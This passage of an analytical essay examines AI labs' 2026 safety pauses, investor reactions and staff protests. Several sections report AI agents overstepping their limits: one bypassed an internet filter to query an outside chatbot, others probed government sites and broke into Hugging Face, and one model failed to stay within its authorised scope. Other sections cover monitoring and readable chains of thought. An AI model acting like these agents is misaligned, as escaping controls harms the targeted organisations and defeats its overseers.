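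| 30 November | Anthropic plans a 14-day wait before new models help to build their successors, and moves more than 100 staff to safety and security | Time to examine each model | Two weeks of research help from each new model | The same |

### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI's August pause was narrower than many headlines suggested. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), limits the two-week stop to RL training on the latest models intended for deployment. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, summarised it more broadly as a pause in frontier training efforts. OpenAI had also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let individual jobs resume after checking them, but a significant number of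 Astra jobs had still not resumed on 18 August.

The postponed training run probably did not produce Astra, at least not the version that customers received, although The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* described Astra as the model that would come from that run. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it held the run until 28 August, and AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the release began on 3 September, six days later. The August pause slowed OpenAI's research, but its new flagship still reached customers 16 days after the announcement.

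In The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman says that the whole field will have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI paused without any promise that its rivals would slow down too. In the race models, slowing down alone puts a lab at a greater disadvantage than slowing down together with its rivals.

The September pause went further. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), quoted OpenAI's plan to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models after an agent in a training run slipped past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), instead linked the pause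 to agents that had probed American government sites over the summer. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would first need to be confident in its additional safeguards.

This pause is probably the costliest decision in the table. Only models that use tools can do research, so the pause directly slowed autonomous development. OpenAI later said the pause had done real harm to its competitive position, but the company had a reason to stress the harm because it wanted national rules that would bind its rivals.

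GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in which researchers appear to have affected a release. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the model over safety concerns its researchers had raised. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal* in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), added that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The decision is evidence that staff supplied important information, but only weak evidence that they had leverage, because the test results alone may have persuaded the executives, even if they did not fear that any researchers would leave.

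OpenAI also gave up less money than it appears. Companies do not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so this was safety that customers can see and will pay for. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

### The listing that OpenAI postponed

*Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman said on 11 September that it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", "given everything happening with safety". OpenAI had already been leaning towards going public in 2027 for months, so safety may not have caused the delay. If it did, OpenAI gave up a large, early source of money for the sake of safety.

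In June OpenAI announced that it had filed a confidential prospectus and that a listing might "be a while", because some things were easier to do as a private company. Ma recalls that later that month the *New York Times* reported that the listing would probably move to 2027. One of the main considerations was the listing of SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then tumbled. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", though she left open an earlier date if business went well. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) adds that she said the $122 billion from March gave the company flexibility.

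Safety concerns may have settled a decision that was already nearly made. In Dahl's terms, if the probability of a delay was already 0.9 in August and the alarm in September raised it to 1, the alarm's effect was only 0.1. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, thinks the fears are valid but wonders whether executives find it easier to discuss a future catastrophe than present problems. She notes that investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and now face a long wait to sell.

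A delayed listing could still make later caution easier. Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so it could make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest. A private company also has no daily share price from which its managers and the public can see how investors judge each decision.

### Anthropic's call for a slowdown, and the delay that followed

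Anthropic's first pauses drew less attention. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and stopped using its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stresses that pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and evaluators enough time to confirm it, not halting model training.

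Anthropic committed only to letting evaluators in, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but he also thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would not slow autonomous development inside a lab, because the lab could keep using the withheld models. The promise about evaluators also proved hard to keep in full. thezvi credits the labs with letting evaluators in but says that evaluators have not been given an employee's full access, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property.

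Anthropic was about to sell shares when the essay came out. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions a cynical reading of it as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he accepts Amodei's worries as sincere. The essay alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right, because Anthropic would have given up very little at that stage by calling for joint restraint, whether or not it was sincere.

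The decisions Amodei announced on 30 November were more expensive. He said Anthropic needed the training delay to protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) and to improve alignment. He promised to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company had also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards and limited the internal use of another, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. The limit on internal use is unusual among the year's decisions because it applied to a model that no customer would have seen.

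Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first engineers to change jobs came mainly from the pre-training, RL and inference teams, and that the next group of more than 100 included senior technical leaders. That group is about 2 per cent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but such people are much harder to replace than one would expect from that percentage. Some of the work also served Anthropic commercially. The company fixed more than 18,000 security issues and built restricted clusters that make its technology harder to steal.

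The 14-day wait applies to newly trained models that advance Anthropic's capabilities, and the company describes it as an experiment. Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which is four to six times as long. He evidently thinks two weeks is too short, or at least shorter than he would accept if every lab had to wait. A possible reason, based on the two-lab game, is that a lab that waits alone gives its rivals two weeks to speed up their research with their newest models, while a wait for every lab leaves their order roughly unchanged.

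### Launches that went ahead, and a lab that would not join

OpenAI and Anthropic continued to sell new models throughout these months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, according to Reuters in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). IANS notes that Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with improvements in coding, reasoning and image understanding. Anthropic therefore had new models on sale when it went public on 19 November and when it postponed training the next one.

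Google also went ahead. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the same week that news broke of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026).

Mark Zuckerberg implied in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He added that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Meta could start and end that delay as it liked, unlike a limit shared across the industry.

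Meta is a useful comparison because advertising pays for its research and Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. If impatient investors were the main obstacle to restraint, he should have been among the first to support a slowdown. His position suggests that a leader's own judgement, or his fear of falling further behind, can keep a lab racing even when shareholders can't force it to. The same freedom lets Anthropic's founders choose a delay. When founders control a lab, their differing beliefs seem to matter more.

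### Could a six-week delay be cheap?

Amodei calls the six-week delay "substantial" because, he says, leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up about half its lead. Each week also matters more because Anthropic is progressing faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six weeks in late 2026 would bring as much progress on such tasks as twelve weeks did in late 2025.

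Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the cost in dollars, but it is possible to find a rough ceiling for the lost revenue. Revenue grew 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, to about $17 billion, according to AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). Suppose that it kept growing at that rate and that every dollar of growth depended on new models, so that the delay moved the whole growth path back by 42 days. Revenue at any moment would then be lower by

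1 − 1.47^(−42/91) ≈ 16%

That is about $2.7 billion on $17 billion a quarter. The true figure is probably much lower, because growth was already slowing and some of that growth comes from new customers for existing models. For comparison, Anthropic's listing had brought in about $79 billion eleven days earlier.

How much Anthropic gave up by delaying also depends on what the other labs were doing. Alberto argues that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, Anthropic's only close rival was OpenAI, whose best models had just been idle for part of the autumn. In the public-information race, a leader can give up some of its lead for safety and still finish first. A delay in those conditions is still a sacrifice, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with three strong competitors a few weeks behind.

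### Could the labs have been short of computers?

A lab short of chips might have to postpone a training run anyway and could win some credit by calling the delay a safety measure. Anthropic's schedule is consistent with this. The company had told investors that customers wanted more capacity than it could supply, and it expected the last of the SpaceXAI computers in December, shortly before the new start date for pre-training. Even the transfer of staff fits to some extent, because pre-training engineers have less to do without a big model to train.

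But a chip shortage does not explain why Anthropic would restrict one particular model inside the company while testing continued, and it does not explain OpenAI's August decisions well. OpenAI sorted its paused jobs by whether they could run code or reach the internet, while a company trying to save chips would have sorted them by how much capacity they used. OpenAI also added monitoring, which takes up more capacity. However, the run it held back longest was its largest, as would be expected if it were short of chips.

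Events in January could help show whether a computer shortage explains the delay. If the new computers arrive on time and Anthropic still extends the delay because its safety work is behind, a shortage becomes an unlikely explanation. If training begins as soon as the computers are ready, it will still be hard to tell whether the shortage or the safety work was the reason.

### How much computing power goes to safety

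When a lab says it gives a certain share of its computing power to safety, the figure means little unless the reader knows what it is a share of. Two well-known figures from OpenAI are both 20 per cent but measure different things.

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Because that amount is fixed, its share of the company's total computing power shrinks as the company grows. If a lab has secured 100 units and promises 20 of them over four years, it promises 5 a year. Once the lab uses 1,000 units a year, those 5 are only 0.5 per cent of the total. Kahn (2024) reported from unnamed sources, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, that the Superalignment team never received even the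 promised amount. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system adds 20 per cent to the inference compute (the computing used to run models) that it monitors. The Straits Times wrote that monitoring would require 20 per cent more computing power, which readers could easily take to mean a fifth of the company's total. If OpenAI used 100 units of computing in total and monitored 30 units of inference, the system would add 6 units. The money is well spent if the system works as OpenAI intends. It alerts people within 30 minutes of a concern, and they are expected to stop the activity if they can't rule out a real violation within another 30. Monitoring also lets OpenAI run its most capable models with less danger, so the spending supports capability work as well as safety.

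Anthropic has not published a comparable percentage. Amodei writes that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction of our efforts" to studying AI risks, addressing them and informing the public. Those efforts could include salaries, policy papers and management time. His November promises concern people and dates, which outsiders can check more easily than how computing power is divided. However, only Anthropic and its evaluators can see what the transferred staff do.

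A lab also has to decide what counts as safety work. Training that stops a model from exceeding its instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab could record the same computer-hours as safety work or as product development. Comparing labs would require measuring the share of each lab's total computing that goes to a common list of safety activities.

### What investors did

Nothing suggests that investors abandoned either company. On 29 September, four days after OpenAI's broadest pause became public and a day after news of the shelved model, Reuters published *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (September 2026), based on a Bloomberg report. OpenAI had been valued at $852 billion in March, when $30 billion would have bought about 3.5 per cent of the company. At $1.4 trillion it would buy about 2.1 per cent, so if the deal went through on those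 terms, OpenAI would be raising money more cheaply after two pauses than it could in March. But $1.4 trillion was only OpenAI's target. Talks may also have started before the September pause, and investors may have cared far more about the company's revenue than about the pauses.

Anthropic's share sale gives firmer evidence, because investors put money in. The company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the advertised range and two months after its chief executive called for a slowdown. AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) puts the offering at 980 million shares, 956.4 million from the company and the rest from existing holders. The sale raised $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering. Demand was strong even though buyers had read about embedded evaluators and possible limits on progress.

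They had not yet learned of the training delay. The share price moved as follows:

| Date | Event | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Offering price | $83.00 |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 |
| 20 November | Close | $88.91 |
| 24 November | Close | Below $83 |
| 27 November | Close | $91.88 |
| 30 November | Close on the day of the delay | $106.45 |
| 1 December | Close | $110.76 |

The second day's price shows how much the general market matters. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Fell About 20% From Its First Trade* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index lost about 5 per cent that day.

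### Why the jump on 30 November is hard to read

Economists usually judge the market's reaction to an announcement with an event study. It compares the share's actual return with the return that the market's own movement predicts:

abnormal return = R − (α + βRₘ)

R is the share's return on the day, and Rₘ is the market's. β measures how strongly the share usually moves when the market does, and α is the share's usual return on a day when the market is flat. Researchers estimate α and β from ordinary trading before the event, often over 100 days or more.

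Shortly before 1 p.m. in New York on 30 November, Anthropic's shares were up 10.5 per cent and the Nasdaq was up 1.2 per cent, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026). If α is zero, the abnormal return at that moment was 9.3 percentage points with a β of 1 and 8.1 with a β of 2. The market's rise therefore explains only a small part of the gain.

It is much harder to say whether such a gain was unusual for Anthropic. The shares had traded on only six days, which give five daily close-to-close returns, and fitting α and β uses up two of those five pieces of information. Suppose that the share's return typically misses the prediction by 5 percentage points. With 120 earlier returns, an abnormal return of about 10 points would pass the usual test, which allows a false alarm one time in twenty. With five, it would have to be about 17 points. Anthropic's entire gain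 for the day was 15.9 per cent, so a jump that would count as unusual for an established company could fail the test here. The first week after a listing is also a poor guide to normal trading. Anthropic's shares opened 34 per cent above the offering price and closed below it on the fourth day.

Even with a longer history, other news would make the delay's effect hard to isolate. AktienCheck lists three further causes of the rise on 30 November. There were reports that Anthropic would soon make an announcement about encryption, some traders thought November's revenue had beaten expectations, and the shares joined MSCI's global indexes at the close, which meant that funds tracking those indexes had to buy them. AI shares in general were also recovering. The delay could have lowered Anthropic's price by 3 per cent while everything else raised it by 19 per cent, and the overall rise would have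 been the same. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* classed the delay as neutral news because it might postpone a product but could also increase trust in the company's AI.

Prices from the minutes before and after Amodei published his essay would be more informative, because fewer other events could affect them in so short a time. But even those prices would reflect only how the news differed from what investors expected. Investors who had read his September essay and the prospectus's warnings may have expected some delay, and may have been relieved that it was only six weeks.

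### Tolerant investors or careful choices?

Markets could stay calm after a pause because investors tolerate caution, or because labs choose only as much caution as their investors will tolerate. Suppose a lab's leaders think a six-week delay is right and investors would accept 26 weeks. The lab waits six weeks, and its share price holds. Now suppose the leaders think 26 weeks is right but investors would accept only eight. A lab afraid of its investors might again announce a six-week delay, and the price would again hold. The public record would be the same in both cases, even though investors had no influence in the first and shortened the delay by 20 weeks in the second.

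The order of events at Anthropic is consistent with the second case. The company published an essay that cost it little before its listing, launched new models ten days before the listing, and announced the expensive delay eleven days after it, once it had the money. It had also dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. But after the listing, Anthropic had less need to please investors than at any time in its history, and its founders could outvote them. If fear of shareholders had been holding its leaders back, they could then have announced a much longer delay. They chose six weeks, which suggests that something else was limiting them by then. Amodei's stated reason is that a longer stop would let authoritarian states build the technology first.

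OpenAI's September pause is harder to explain as an effort to please investors, because a company trying to protect a fundraising round would not normally stop most work on its best models with no date for resuming. But OpenAI had less choice than Anthropic did in November. Its agents had escaped more than once, and another break-in could have led to lawsuits or a government order, which investors would have disliked more than a pause.

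Anthropic's 14-day wait is the best evidence of how much delay a lab will accept on its own, because Amodei has published both the wait he will impose on his company and the 60 to 90 days he thinks the law should require. Anthropic is not yet willing to wait the extra 46 to 76 days alone. Competition seems a likelier reason than investor pressure, since a law would remove competitors' advantage but leave Anthropic's shareholders in place. The two pressures are connected, though, because investors pay most for the leading lab, and a lab that waited 90 days alone might soon have to raise money while in second place.

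## Staff protests, resignations and dismissals

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 asking for more caution, and both companies then slowed down somewhat. It is hard to tell from those months alone whether the requests caused the slowdown. Older disputes help because enough time has passed to see which concessions lasted.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees, and eventually about 4,000, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About a dozen people resigned.

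On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons. Google had put the value of the contract at $9 million, less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of its parent company's $111 billion revenue in 2017. According to leaked emails, executives expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, still only about 0.2 per cent of that revenue. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It cited the new principles but also admitted that it lacked some of the required certifications, so it may not have given up much.

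The staff got Google out of Maven, but other contractors, including Palantir, carried on with it. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge on weapons after less than seven years, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI. By then Google seemed less afraid of its employees. It had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

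### OpenAI's staff against its board

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday most employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign, and about 95 per cent eventually signed. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days.

No other protest by AI researchers has threatened to withhold so much labor, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, made the threat believable. It had announced that it would hire Altman, and according to the letter it had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI who wanted one. Employees could therefore have moved together to a company with plenty of computers, instead of finding new jobs separately and losing their colleagues. Because the offer came from an investor, the episode cannot show how much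 the staff would have achieved without an investor's help.

Many employees also stood to lose money, because Altman's dismissal put a planned share sale in doubt. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Employees may have had other motives for signing too. The board explained itself poorly, many employees admired Altman, and it must have been uncomfortable to be one of the few who did not sign.

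Some of the people most worried about safety appear not to have signed. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names four: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by mid-May 2024.

### The departures of 2024

That May, Transformer counted eight recent departures of safety-minded people, including those four. Some had resigned, but OpenAI had dismissed two, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes the internal investigation that preceded the dismissals. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation.

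Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI closed the team and spread its remaining members across its other research. Hirschman warned that when people leave an organisation, protest within it can weaken, and that probably happened here. Of ten researchers and policy staff who had contributed to a safety grants programme in December 2023, only three still worked at OpenAI five months later.

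The former employees did win a smaller dispute. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in *Vox* on 17 May. Within a week, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreements.

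Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and had not known about them. The bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit could explain why OpenAI backed down, even if it did not fear losing more staff. OpenAI also gave up very little by backing down, apart from its former employees' silence.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman saw the messages, which they describe in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (2026).

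This is the clearest known case of staff asking a lab to accept a delay for safety, and the lab refused. Only two people made the request, they made no public threat, and the accident that later proved them right had not yet happened.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 29 July 2026, about two weeks after the break-in, news organisations reported a letter from employees of the largest AI companies. The signatories wanted the US government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). They were particularly concerned about automated AI research.

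Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees. That would mean the labs employ between 14,000 and 17,000 people in total. The protest was large by the standards of most industries, but the share who signed was far below the 95 per cent who backed Altman. People who did not sign may have agreed with the letter but feared for their jobs, or thought it pointless.

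The signatories did not threaten to stop work, and they addressed their request to the government, so no lab had to accept or refuse it. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, and Anthropic reported its own on 31 August. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, writes that the labs acted partly in response to the letter. But each company was then also investigating incidents in which its own models had taken unauthorised actions, and she gives no evidence that separates the letter's effect from that of the incidents. OpenAI's pause dealt mainly with the faults the break-in had exposed, such as jobs that could run code or reach the internet. To satisfy the signatories, a lab would more naturally have limited how much research its models did.

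### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff didn't understand what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff did but felt they had to be first because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

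Coxon's post mattered more to Anthropic than the loss of one researcher because his colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar statements. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), one Anthropic employee told a group chat that Coxon had said what they had all been saying.

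Coxon's departure seems to have made it easier, at least for a few weeks, for the remaining staff to speak up. Six employees told reporters that some staff were now urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place.

Altman told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, a few days after Coxon's post. The timing is consistent with staff having persuaded them, but Amodei may have started his 3,800-word essay before the post. Neither statement committed a lab to slowing down alone. On 28 August, OpenAI had started training a model much more powerful than Astra, and it did not stop training until agents caused more trouble later in September.

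The accident also influenced Coxon's decision to resign. He told reporters that the break-in had increased his worries and that METR's report on it was a shock. The accident may therefore have led to the report, then to his resignation and then to the chief executives' statements, with staff passing on and amplifying an alarm they had not started. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention after the post, which would also have put outside pressure on the executives.

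Other resignations that year achieved much less. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left warning that the world was in peril, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports no concession from either company. Coxon had resigned after an accident that made his warning easier to believe. Seniority does not explain why his resignation achieved more, because Sharma held a more senior post.

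### Greg Brockman's cancelled donation

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. It supports candidates who favour AI development and oppose strict regulation. It had announced that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The couple paid the first $25 million, but in June 2026 Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that he and Anna had no plans to give more (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, citing the *New York Times*).

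Employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Nobody has published a count of the critics or any threat to leave. Brockman wrote that he felt terrible that the fund had "become so much of a distraction for people here". This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because he was not writing for the public and he named the staff's reaction. However, he was trying to calm his readers, which gave him a reason to flatter them. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) also credits the employees, based on internal messages.

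He had other reasons to stop. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* reports that in February he was still defending his political giving, although users angry about his support for Donald Trump had begun a campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions. In May he said he disagreed with some of the fund's spending. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, credited the reversal to progressive politicians who had tried to make the fund toxic. These explanations are compatible, because a fund that embarrasses OpenAI in public is also more likely to upset its staff.

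Brockman had already sent his message when some employees said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival fund, the Guardrails Alliance. Their announcement therefore could not have prompted his message.

The reversal held through the autumn, and by the end of October Leading the Future was losing donors and retreating, according to Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026). But the donation was the Brockmans' own money, so the reversal cost OpenAI nothing, and it did not change the company's training plans.

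### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had argued for keeping AI systems open to human inspection, an issue much more directly related to autonomous development than a political donation is.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it to find out what an agent is planning. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, that urged labs to keep this reasoning readable. In the summer of 2026, staff at several labs discussed designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one.

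On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused, and the company began investigating the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what followed. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

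OpenAI says it found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond anything the researchers have described. It has not said publicly what the breach was. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, its research leaders say they had championed the three researchers' voices and were sad to lose them.

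The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak's job included talking to METR, as OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in. He says a manager told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared his proposal with Greenblatt, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, later opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

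Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term interests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, finds the reasons weak and suspects a pretext. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests instead that OpenAI was angry about the leak and dismissed people who happened to be close to it. That explanation fits the way the investigation began, and it could be true even if nobody at OpenAI wanted to silence safety researchers, but it is unproven. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the secrets it is trying to protect.

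The effect on other employees could be much the same in all three cases. They know that colleagues who worked closely with outside investigators lost their jobs, but not exactly why. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to speak to outsiders or raise concerns. Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 will not reassure them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he also lost his job after sharing a document with outside researchers, and that he also said it was harmless.

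On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's leaders. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI said it agreed that monitoring needed a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. It later described a pilot in which METR and Redwood staff worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. So the dismissals did not end outside scrutiny, as Korbak had feared they would. But OpenAI did not reinstate the researchers, and its agreement about monitoring leaves it free to adopt the disputed designs until its rivals agree as well.

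### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh led the team that runs Anthropic's internal research infrastructure. He left around September 2026 and published a 4,000-word letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the letter. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's staff believe only their company will take the right precautions, so keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and each compromise on safety seems worthwhile if it preserves the lead. He adds that the worse Anthropic thinks of OpenAI, the more easily it can justify going faster.

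This corresponds to enmity, e, in the race model, except that the motive is moral rather than selfish. Zarkesh proposes that Amodei and Altman talk directly to reduce it. He cites OpenAI's decision on 22 November to publish data about its models' pre-training as an example of building trust. Labs normally guard such data closely, and OpenAI had no promise that its rivals would publish theirs.

Anthropic declined to comment. It had announced its training delay the day before the letter was published, so the published letter cannot have caused the delay, and Zarkesh gives the company credit for delaying. He may have made the same arguments before he left, but there is no public record of how his managers responded.

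### Do staff win on everything except pace?

| Case | What staff wanted | Who took part | Work they withheld or threatened to withhold | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | An end to Project Maven | About 4,000 signatories | About a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse, but dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Altman's return | About 95% of staff | Nearly everyone's | Altman returned within five days |
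| OpenAI, 2024 | More resources for safety | Leike and some colleagues | The work of those who resigned | OpenAI closed the team |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Freedom to criticise after leaving | Kokotajlo and other former staff | None | OpenAI withdrew the terms |
| OpenAI, before July 2026 | Better monitoring of tests | Two employees | None | Executives refused |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | An end to Brockman's donations | Unknown | None known | Brockman kept the second $25 million |
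| Several labs, July 2026 | Government action to slow AI | 1,386 signatories | None | Pauses, which also followed the break-in |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | An end to the race | Coxon, with colleagues' support | One researcher's | Amodei's essay, and a training delay in November |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Models that people can monitor | Three researchers and some colleagues | None | OpenAI dismissed the three and agreed in principle |
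| Anthropic, December 2026 | Talks with OpenAI | One former employee | None | No comment |

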